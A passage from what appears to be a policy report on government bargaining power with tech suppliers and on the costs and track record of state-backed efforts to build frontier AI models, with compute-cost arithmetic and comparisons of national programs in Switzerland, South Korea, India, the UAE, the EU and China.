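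SpaceX also objected to some uses of Starlink. In early 2023, after Ukrainian forces had used it in attacks, the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it was "never, never meant to be weaponized". Because SpaceX runs the network, it could enforce limits on use, much as a lab can with a model it hosts. Ukraine also needed SpaceX to keep working on the system. When Russia tried to jam the signal, the company changed its software to resist the jamming.

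The US and Ukrainian governments had little to threaten SpaceX with. No other operator had a comparable network, and SpaceX was already losing money on the service, by Musk's account, so it had less to fear from losing the customer. Washington could offer money, and on June 1, 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had hired SpaceX to serve Ukraine. *Pentagon confirms SpaceX deal for Ukraine Starlink services* (Defense News, 2023) reported that the Pentagon withheld the cost, timing and length of the contract for security reasons.

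By then SpaceX had announced Starshield, a separate service for government agencies, especially those in national security. In December 2024 SpaceX received a contract to connect 2,500 more Starlink terminals in Ukraine to Starshield, which 500 already had. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024) describes the service as an encrypted signal, carried over Starlink, that is harder to hack or jam.

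A separate military version, such as SpaceX's Starshield, may suit both sides. The company can keep its civilian product out of the fighting, at least formally, and the military gets a service built for its needs. But Starshield runs on SpaceX's satellites, so it did not give Ukraine or the Pentagon another supplier. It may have given them firmer promises, but the Pentagon has not published the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX gave up the right to restrict how Ukraine uses the service.

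### Project Maven

Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. The Pentagon had started the drone-footage program in 2017 to bring commercial AI into military work, and Google was its main industry partner.

The employees got Google to leave Maven, but the program continued without it. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, recount how the data analytics company Palantir quickly took over Google's contract, while Microsoft, Amazon and the image-recognition firm Clarifai also worked on the program. Google could only threaten to leave, and the threat had little effect because other companies wanted the job. The project was also only a year old, so little had been built around Google's software.

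The Pentagon's position is weaker now. Maven's main product is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web and uses AI tools to recommend targets. The US military has used it for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the United States and its allies. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025.

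In a March 9, 2026 memorandum, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made the Maven system a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the Pentagon's budget. He wrote that this would provide "stable funding" (DefenseScoop, 2026). By then every regional command was using the system (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026).

The Pentagon can depend on two companies for the same task, because language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others run inside a Palantir platform. Officials who want to change the model have to consider how it fits into the platform, and replacing the platform would mean moving the data and retraining users in every command.

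Toh and Mullins trace this to decades in which the government gave technical work to contractors and gave up its own ability to build and maintain systems. They want it to rebuild that ability, above all for the data used to train military AI, while continuing to buy commercial products. They are making an argument rather than reporting a study, and the government did have some expertise. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which specializes in analyzing imagery, was responsible for Maven until Feinberg ordered the program moved to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. But an agency can know enough to run a program and still be unable to rebuild what the contractor owns.

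### Law, rivals and expertise

| Case | Legal power | Another supplier | Government's own expertise | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Aircraft Factory | Quota for government-built aircraft, soon suspended | Several private makers, plus the factory | Strong, from building aircraft | Industry kept most of the work; the Navy could check prices |
| Clipper chip | Export licensing, used and then challenged in court | Many, including free software | Strong, but the chip was flawed | The companies |
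| Satellite images | Shutter control, unused | None selling images as sharp | Strong, with better satellites of its own | The Pentagon, by paying |
| Starlink | No public use of one | None of similar size | Unclear from the public record | SpaceX got paid; Ukraine kept its service |
| Project Maven | No public use of one | Several in 2018; replacing Palantir now would be harder | Enough to oversee the program; disputed beyond that | The Pentagon, over Google; Palantir then gained a strong position |

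The American government got its way most easily when it paid. When it used its legal powers, it either demanded more than it could carry out, as with the aircraft quota, or risked a fight it might lose. Those powers were still of some use. Space Imaging may have found a sale more attractive because it knew the government could try to censor its pictures, and the export rules kept strong encryption out of many products for years. Both effects are hard to measure.

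Rival suppliers helped the government when it was buying for itself, but not when it was trying to control what everyone could buy. The Pentagon could replace Google because other companies were available. In the encryption dispute, customers who disliked Clipper could go elsewhere. With satellite images, having a single seller made it easier for the Pentagon to buy the whole supply. A government buying an AI model therefore benefits from having many suppliers, but their presence makes it harder to impose a safety rule if customers can turn to a foreign lab or an open-weight model.

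Expertise helped most when the government used it to judge an offer. Building five TS-1 fighters itself could help the Navy judge the price of the other 34 because they were the same aircraft. An AI agency could not check a lab's price as precisely, since it has neither the lab's weights nor its training methods. It would still learn from a modest training run of its own what chips, data and engineers cost, and how a model's behavior changes with training. In the Clipper case, expertise could not persuade anyone to buy a product they did not want.

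Five American disputes are a small and biased sample. They became well known because someone objected. When a supplier quietly accepted a government's conditions, or an agency accepted a supplier's, the record is rarely as clear.

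## What does it cost to build a frontier model?

In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, which required it to publish its accounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and an amended version a week later give governments evidence of what a supplier spends. The US Navy once built an aircraft factory to get this kind of evidence. Anthropic's executives have also begun to disclose how much computing their models take.

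The computing for the final training run of a strong model costs roughly $100 million to $400 million, which many governments could afford. But an organization that produces such a model, and a better one a few months later, spends tens of billions of dollars a year.

### The final training run

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the count covers both pretraining and the training after it.

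In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more. His figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 is a guess.

A worked example turns operations into money. Take a public allocation of 100 million GPU-hours a year, the amount in the European Future AI Initiative. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals about 11,400 chips running all year. Assume that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so assume they reach 40 percent of that peak. An hour has 3,600 seconds, which gives:

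100,000,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost is $200 million. By the same arithmetic, 10^26 operations take about 69 million GPU-hours and cost about $140 million, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have cost less than that to train. This is a rough estimate because Anthropic uses a mix of chips and pays its own prices.

Each assumption could be wrong, and the table shows how much that matters.

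| Assumptions | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: 10^15 per second, 40% utilization, $2 an hour | 1.4 × 10^26 | $200 million |
| Utilization of 25% | 0.9 × 10^26 | $200 million |
| Utilization of 50% | 1.8 × 10^26 | $200 million |
| Price of $3 an hour | 1.4 × 10^26 | $300 million |
| Newer chips: 2.5 × 10^15 per second, $4 an hour | 3.6 × 10^26 | $400 million |
| The base-case chips, for 90 days only | 0.4 × 10^26 | $49 million |

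Utilization may fall during the later stages of training, when the model generates large amounts of text for scoring and memory speed often limits the chips. The $2 price suits a long contract better than a quick purchase. Buying the chips instead would cost about $570 million up front, assuming $50,000 per chip, including its share of the servers, network and building.

The last row matters most because few developers would want a final run to last a year, when the model would be out of date by the end. If the 100 million GPU-hours arrive as a steady supply of 11,400 chips over a year, a 90-day run can use only about a quarter of them. Using them all in 90 days would take about 46,000 chips.

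The allocation is also small compared with the largest runs. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26, which would be two years of the allocation. He expects Anthropic's next, bigger model to need about 1.5 × 10^27, or ten years of the allocation, at a cost of about $2 billion.

### Why one run is not a research program

Before a final training run, researchers train smaller models to compare network designs, mixtures of data and training methods, and many of these trials lead nowhere. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development. Only a minority of that $5 billion went to final training runs of the models it released.

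Anthropic's accounts fit the same pattern. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Even half of the total would pay for more than 30 training runs of 10^26 operations at $140 million each. Anthropic released far fewer than 30 large models in those six months, so experiments and unreleased models must account for much of the difference.

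Small experiments cannot replace all the large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in a small model and a lot in a big one. He uses invented numbers to illustrate this with mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A team that tested it only at the small size would probably discard it. Under the base-case assumptions, one test at 10^25 costs about $14 million, so ten would use 70 percent of the public allocation before the final run began.

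Anthropic's computing bill reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. At that rate, Anthropic spends $200 million in less than two days. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's compute spending for all of 2023 at $433 million. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year.

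Staff cost much less than computing. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter, including $1.1 billion in stock, up from a total of $489 million a year earlier. These figures cover everyone from researchers to sales staff.

Data is the hardest cost to estimate, because labs rarely publish what they spend on it. Much of the text comes from the open web and costs little beyond collecting and cleaning it. Copyright can make the rest expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over about 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The payment was for how it got the books, and buying copies would have cost far less. Labs also pay experts to write and grade answers for the later stages of training. A government can open its own archives to its developers and change its own copyright law, so a state may have its best chance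 of saving money on data.

Data centers are the largest cost. Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of future computing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year, though the commitments run over many years. The company rents most of its capacity and now plans to set up its own data centers, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

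Other firms carry part of the risk. In one deal, a new company funded by three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Dina reports that Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion lease if Anthropic defaults.

### Lab spending beside public research budgets

Anthropic seems to have used between half and two-thirds of its computing for research in the first half of the year. If that share held in the third quarter, the company was spending on research computing at an annual rate of $20 billion to $26 billion. The table compares that with public budgets. The OpenAI figure comes from 2025 accounts that leaked to the press, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of the total went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

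| Spender | Yearly amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 | About $40 billion | All computing, including serving customers |
| Anthropic, research share of that | $20–26 billion | Estimate, computing only |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $34 billion | All costs |
| US Defense Department, request for fiscal 2025 | About $143 billion | Research, development, testing and evaluation |
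| Science and technology within that request | About $17 billion | Research at an earlier stage than weapons development |
| British government, 2025–26 | £20.4 billion (about $27 billion) | All public research and development |

The United States could pay for a lab on this scale. It would take about a sixth of the Pentagon's research and development budget, but most of that budget already goes to developing and testing particular weapons. The lab would cost more than the Pentagon spends on all its earlier-stage science. Britain would have to spend nearly its whole public research budget, including the money for universities and medicine, to match one company's research computing.

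Customers also cover most of a lab's costs. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter and had an operating loss of only $567 million. A government that trained a model for its own agencies would have no such income, so taxpayers would pay the full cost of the research. It could try to sell the model, but then it would compete with the labs for customers.

Governments also start with a small share of the computing power. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that companies held about 80 percent of the computing power in their dataset in 2025, up from 40 percent in 2019. The largest public machine, the American government's El Capitan, had about a fifth of the computing power of the largest private one, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, so the exact shares are uncertain. The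 leading labs have since multiplied their spending, and the public share has probably fallen further.

### Cheaper training helps followers

A government does not have to spend as much as Anthropic does. It could aim to match what the best models could do a year ago, and the cost of doing that falls quickly.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers get the same ability from about one-sixth as much computing each year, a faster improvement than earlier work found. Most tests of AI models become too easy within months or years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. The paper links many tests on one statistical scale, so that models that never took the same test can be compared. Kaplan likewise writes that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in what models can do, but he still calls computing "perhaps the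 most important resource" for AI research.

The cost of matching an existing model may fall faster still. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a sixtyfold annual rate in its title. A commenter objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had made up for weak methods with huge amounts of computing. The commenter accepts that followers can match such wasteful models much more cheaply, but the objection is a good one, and sixfold is the safer figure for planning.

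A sixfold yearly gain helps only teams that have the improved methods. If a lab trains a model with 10^26 operations for $140 million, a team whose methods are a year out of date would need about 6 × 10^26 operations, costing about $830 million, to train an equally good one. A team two years behind would need 36 times the computing, at a cost of about $5 billion. If the yearly gain were threefold, which is closer to earlier estimates, the two teams would pay about $420 million and $1.25 billion. Published research and open-weight models narrow the gap, and the calculation leaves out the cost of experiments. Still, a public program can gain more from knowledge of current methods than from another few thousand chips.

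Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said the company has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. At the base-case price, a 10^25 run costs about $14 million, which a small state or a large university could afford.

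### What money buys slowly

The best methods are secret, so a government cannot simply license them. McCandlish acknowledged that labs usually hide even how much computing they use, and that disclosing it would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. The nonprofit evaluator METR had unusual access to the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

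A government can acquire some of these methods by hiring the people who know them, but it cannot match their pay. Dina cites a TechRadar report that Anthropic's personnel costs exceed $100,000 per employee per month. Nearly two-thirds of that is stock, whose accounting value depends on a soaring share price. Without the stock, the average employee still costs more than $400,000 a year. The General Schedule, the standard pay scale for American civil servants, capped salaries at $195,200 in 2025. Senior researchers earn far more. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

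Governments can get around the pay scale. The contractors that run American national laboratories such as Los Alamos set their own salaries, and a state can pay a university or company to train the model. The kind of American national AI project some people have proposed would almost certainly need one of these routes. Neither would let a public employer offer stock that might multiply in value, but it could offer interesting classified problems, public service and, if it had enough chips, the chance to run large experiments.

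AI may ease the shortage of engineers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a frontier model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing the training run. Anthropic merges more than 80 percent of its production code through Claude, according to PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic* (2026). A government could hire fewer engineers if they worked with a commercial model. But the program would then depend on one of the labs it was meant to replace, and OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models to develop competing ones.

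Chips come from few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training, and Google and Amazon design their own. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the leading chips. Even the labs cannot always get enough. Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter computing under short-term commitments, and reported that this computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts. A government placing a new order would compete with customers who have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars.

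Money also cannot quickly buy millions of users. A lab with that many users sees which answers they reject, where coding tasks fail and what they try to make the model do. Within its privacy rules, it can use this data to choose what to train next. A model that serves one ministry would produce far less of this data, although the ministry's staff might give better feedback on the tasks they know.

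Public spending is also slow. The Pentagon starts preparing a budget about two years before it can spend the money. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the computing needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 36 in that time. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in a single quarter. To move as fast, a government would need a fund that officials could spend without legislative approval for each purchase, and it would have to accept that some of the money would be wasted.

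### Adapting an open-weight model

A government can avoid most of these costs by starting from someone else's weights. At $2 per GPU-hour, the computing for Singapore's adaptation of a Meta model would cost about $150,000, compared with about $12 million for training Switzerland's Apertus from scratch. The public allocation in the worked example would cover more than 1,300 adaptations the size of Singapore's.

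The cost of adapting an existing model depends on the method. Lu and colleagues list several, including continued pretraining on a large new body of text, perhaps in a national language, and instruction tuning on examples of requests and good answers. LoRA, a cheaper technique, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust the model's calculations. Developers can also use safety tuning to change which requests the model refuses.

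At these prices, the chips are a minor expense. Ten engineers at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, more than ten times the computing bill for the Singaporean model. Preparing the data, testing the model and running it would add to the total.

A government that adapts an existing model inherits its pretraining data, which the government usually cannot inspect, and its design and size, which largely determine how much each answer costs. Further training teaches a model a language or a set of rules much more easily than it raises a weak model to the level of the best, so the starting model limits the result. Even training on harmless data can weaken the refusals that the original developer built in, so the government has to test the model's safeguards again after each round.

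If the developer publishes a new version, the government can adapt it cheaply too, though it has to redo the tests. If not, the government must find another base model or pay for its own pretraining.

### How fast a finished model falls behind

The leading models have been improving faster, which shortens the useful life of a new one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index, which combines many tests of AI ability, grew almost twice as fast over the last two years it studied as over the two years before. It dated the change to around April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

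PitchBook puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months. This is an analyst's judgment in a note for investors, but it fits the pace at which labs retire their models. The labs are also further ahead than their released models suggest. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

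If a government started a year-long run in January 2027 and then spent three months on further training and tests, its model would reach users in spring 2028. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a lab could by then match the $200 million run for less than $33 million. To keep up, the government would have to start its next run before it had finished testing this one, so it should budget for a series of models, with experiments between them.

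How much the delay matters depends on the work. A model that sorts letters or translates forms can stay in use for years if it does the job well. A security team that uses a model to find flaws in government software needs to keep up with attackers, who can rent a newer model as soon as a lab releases it.

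## How close to the frontier have state-backed programs come?

No state-backed program has yet produced a model that matched the best one available at its release. Falcon 180B probably came closest. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, released it in September 2023, when it was the largest open-weight model. Hugging Face, the site where developers share most open models, placed its performance between that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which was then six months old.

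Many more governments have started programs since then. The table compares the main ones outside the United States and China.

| Program | Public support | Computing | Who trains | Who holds the weights | Main model | Gap to the best model at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland: Apertus | About CHF 20 million, plus time on a public supercomputer | About 6 million GPU-hours | Public universities | Anyone | 70 billion weights, September 2025 | About two years, by one engineer's estimate |
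| South Korea: sovereign model contest | 530 billion won (about $390 million) for all teams | About 500 state-rented chips per team at the start | Competing companies | The company, which publishes them | LG's K-EXAONE, 236 billion, around the end of 2025 | 32 points against about 50 |
| India: Sarvam | About $12 million in subsidized computing | 4,096 chips for six months | A startup | The company, which publishes them | 105 billion, February 2026 | Company compares it with a year-old open model |
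| United Arab Emirates: Falcon 180B | Abu Dhabi's research budget | About 7 million GPU-hours | A state institute | The institute, which publishes them | 180 billion, September 2023 | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| United Arab Emirates: K2-V2 | Abu Dhabi's funding of a university | Roughly that of Apertus | A state-funded university | Anyone | 70 billion, December 2025 | 46 points against 73 |
| European Union: OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million budget, €20.6 million of it from the EU | Time on public supercomputers | 20 universities, companies and computing centers | Anyone, under the plan | Research models of about 2 billion in 2025, larger ones planned | Very large for the research models |

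The two pairs of scores come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm that combines many tests into one index. The firm changed the tests between December 2025 and January 2026, so each score can be compared only with the leader's score at the time. Both models scored a little under two-thirds as high as the leader, but that doesn't make them two-thirds as useful, because the hardest tasks separate models most. The other entries in the last column are weaker evidence, and Sarvam's is the company's own comparison.

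### Apertus, a fully public build

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it on September 2, 2025. Swisscom (2025), a telecoms company and partner in the release, reported that EPFL professor Martin Jaggi called it a "blueprint" for a trustworthy, sovereign model at the time. The wider Swiss AI Initiative had about 20 million GPU-hours a year on the Alps supercomputer, and Apertus used nearly a third of one year's total.

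Anyone can inspect the model's weights, training data and code, and the record of how the team trained it. Most developers of open-weight models, including Alibaba and Meta, publish less.

The team also followed stricter data rules than commercial labs do. According to *Apertus*, the model's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), they used only openly available text, filtered out toxic text and personal information, and removed pages whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away. They applied those requests retroactively, dropping a page from an old collection even if its owner had objected only later. They trained the model with the Goldfish objective, which leaves some words out of the scoring. The model gets no feedback on those words, so it is less able to recite a passage from memory.

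A rule of thumb gives the size of the run. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Apertus has 70 billion weights and read about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

That is about a sixteenth of 10^26, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. Computing power therefore explains part of the gap, but not all of it. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours. V3 came out about eight months before Apertus, took less than half as many GPU-hours on slower chips, and was much stronger at programming and mathematics.

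DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments, so the comparison favors DeepSeek. Its engineers also had better methods. V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network for each token, while Apertus runs all of it. The Swiss team also had different goals. About 40 percent of its training text was in languages other than English, and its data rules excluded material that competitors may have used. In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which runs the SEA-LION models, says that full openness means giving up some data and that this reduces performance.

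Early users criticized Apertus harshly, and some called it "unusable". Federico Magnolfi, who works on language technology at the Ticino company Artificialy, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models. In the team's own tests, the largest model scored well below open-weight models of similar size, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

Apertus 1.5, released on July 24, 2026, can interpret images and audio and follows instructions better than its predecessor. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested it in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Liip found that its answers were more useful and that it was more willing to decline when it lacked information. But it still trailed commercial models on faithfulness, meaning whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip had not yet used it for clients. Ibrahim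 notes that some errors came from the software around the model, such as when the search component picked an outdated source for Zurich's population.

The Apertus team does not consider this a failure. "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies," said Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, in CSCS's announcement (2026). Version 2.0 is planned for 2027.

### South Korea's contest among companies

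South Korea set a much higher target, at least 95 percent of the performance of leading global models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build a national foundation model. The teams were led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the startup Upstage and NC AI, part of a video game group. The state would supply chips, data and help with hiring, then drop teams about every six months until two were left.

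A contest has some advantages over a single public lab. The ministry did not have to guess in advance which team was best, and the companies already had engineers and customers. They also added their own money, so the models cost more than the public budget. But the contest divided a small supply of chips. About 500 chips running for four months provide 1.4 million GPU-hours, a quarter of what Apertus used, although the Korean teams had faster chips. The whole budget of 530 billion won is less than Anthropic spends on computing in four days.

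The ministry announced the first results in January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgment for 35 and user ratings for 25. LG came first in all three, scoring 33.6, 31.6 and 25 for a total of 90.2. SK Telecom, whose A.X K1 model had 519 billion weights, and Upstage also advanced.

The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two. NC AI scored too low. The ministry dropped Naver Cloud, one of the country's strongest AI companies, because its model read images with a component whose weights came from Alibaba's Qwen models. Naver said the component was a standard part that it could replace, but the ministry required each team to start from untrained weights and do all the training itself.

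Upstage faced a similar accusation when the head of another Korean AI company claimed that Upstage's model derived from one by the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage showed its training records at a public session, and the accuser apologized. These disputes arose because developers everywhere reuse published designs and code. The Korean rule allows that but not the reuse of trained weights. This is a workable line, but following it reveals little about how good a model is. A government that cares mainly about not losing access might reasonably accept a foreign component if it holds a copy.

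The ministry reopened one place, and in February 2026 gave it to Motif Technologies, a small company.

Whether LG had met the 95 percent target depends on the model used for comparison. LG reported that K-EXAONE's scores on 13 tests averaged 104 percent of those of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B. On the Artificial Analysis index, K-EXAONE ranked seventh among open-weight models, a strong result for a model trained on so few chips. Its score of 32 was about 64 percent of that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the best model of any kind.

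### India, the Emirates and OpenEuroLLM

India has mostly subsidized computing power. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about $1.2 billion over five years, and the government has since offered researchers and startups access to tens of thousands of chips at less than a dollar per GPU-hour. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam, a startup in Bengaluru, to build the country's first sovereign language model and gave it the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months.

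If fully used, Sarvam's computing allocation would have come to about 18 million GPU-hours, three times what Apertus took, but it had to cover several models and all the experiments. Sarvam's first release that year, Sarvam-M, was adapted from a model by the French lab Mistral, and critics in India asked why a sovereign program had started with a French model.

In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models that it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion weights, and soon published both. Its co-founder Pratyush Kumar said the larger one beat DeepSeek's R1, an earlier-generation open model that was by then more than a year old, on most benchmarks. India is also funding a public project, BharatGen, a consortium led by the technology institute IIT Bombay that has a much larger grant than Sarvam and works on models for 22 Indian languages.

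The Emirates began earlier than most and could spend without much public debate. Falcon 180B took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, by the same rule of thumb. Apertus, two years later, took only about 1.5 times as many, while the largest commercial training runs had grown many times over. The Emirati institutes then turned mostly to smaller and more efficient models. K2 Think, a reasoning model that the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released in September 2025, was built on Alibaba's Qwen. The university trained its successor, K2-V2, from scratch and published both the data and the weights. Artificial Analysis ranked K2-V2 joint first for openness.

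OpenEuroLLM, the European Union's project, is the most thinly spread. It started in February 2025 with three years to build open models for all the EU's official languages and several others. Its €37.4 million budget pays mainly for staff, because the computing comes from Europe's public supercomputers, where the project must apply for time alongside climate scientists and physicists. Twenty organizations share the money, an average of less than €2 million each. This arrangement suits collecting text in many languages, but it would be a poor way to manage one large training run, where a small team has to make quick decisions about a very expensive machine.

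### What the European Future AI Initiative is

On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. Press reports describe it as a lab for frontier models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the countries want to rely less on American and Chinese providers and expect the lab to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

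The founders' announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes the project more narrowly. They call EFAI an open, non-profit research lab, and the section on what it will build is headed "Beyond Large Language Models". They want it to take on projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need more computing and engineering than a university has. They will judge its success by whether it keeps AI researchers in Europe and produces scientific breakthroughs and new startups. EFAI may well train large models, but its founders have not promised one that matches the best.

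The word "frontier" may have come from an earlier plan for a public-private "Frontier AI initiative", which was to be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. In its comments on the proposal, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cited an Epoch AI estimate that only organizations with billion-dollar budgets would be able to do frontier training from 2027.

EFAI's annual budget is smaller than that. The founders promise more than €1 billion to start. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's German parent group, have committed €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. The participating countries plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, worth about $200 million a year at the price used earlier. Together, these annual contributions equal about 1 percent of Anthropic's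 current spending on computing.

It is a lot by European public standards, though. The yearly computing would cover about 16 training runs the size of Apertus, leaving plenty of room for experiments. The computing is still only planned, and the countries also have to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body through which several states can run a project together. The Commission has promised to speed up the consortium's approval.

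Choosing research over a race also has a drawback. If EFAI finds a better method and publishes it, as its commitment to open science implies, American and Chinese labs can use it too, and they have far more chips. Europe would still have the people who understood the method first, but that would help only if they stayed.

Others in Europe want to compete directly. In *Le prix de l'indépendance à l'âge de l'IA*, Gressani (2026) draws on the proposed Prométhée plan to argue that France could still afford a frontier lab. *IPCEI AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Dutch enterprise agency RVO, lists a "sovereign foundation model" as one part of a planned European project, under a type of scheme that lets several governments subsidize companies together.

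### Computing without a builder

The EU's largest AI investment is in data centers. The EU first planned four "gigafactories" with around 100,000 of the latest chips each, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*. By July 2026, when the Commission asked companies to bid, the number had risen to seven, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026).

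One such site could train a frontier model if a single developer had all of it for three months. Under the same cautious assumptions about chip speed as before, 100,000 chips running for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer chips would perform more.

The financing makes this unlikely. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the Commission expects each site to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, and that the call for bids asks for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Open Future, which campaigns for public digital infrastructure, calls the plan a risky way to gain sovereignty and describes the public money as guaranteed demand for the sites. An operator that has to repay its investors will rent chips to whoever pays, including foreign labs if the contract allows it. Europe would gain a place to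 train a frontier model, which it has lacked, but it would still need a team able to use a whole site for one good training run, and neither OpenEuroLLM nor EFAI is set up to do that.

### Is China a counterexample?

Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, some months behind the strongest American ones. Most of these models come from companies, so they are limited evidence of what a state program can achieve. Alibaba makes Qwen, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, that paid for its chips and staff. Moonshot and Zhipu are startups with private and public investors.

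Chinese state institutions have also built models themselves. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the national science ministry support, announced Wu Dao 2.0. It had 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it never became a product that many people used. The state-owned operator China Telecom and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have since trained large models too, but they have not overtaken the companies.

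The state has instead supplied much of what the companies need:

- Money for chips and startups. A third national semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, and a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. City governments have bought shares in Zhipu.
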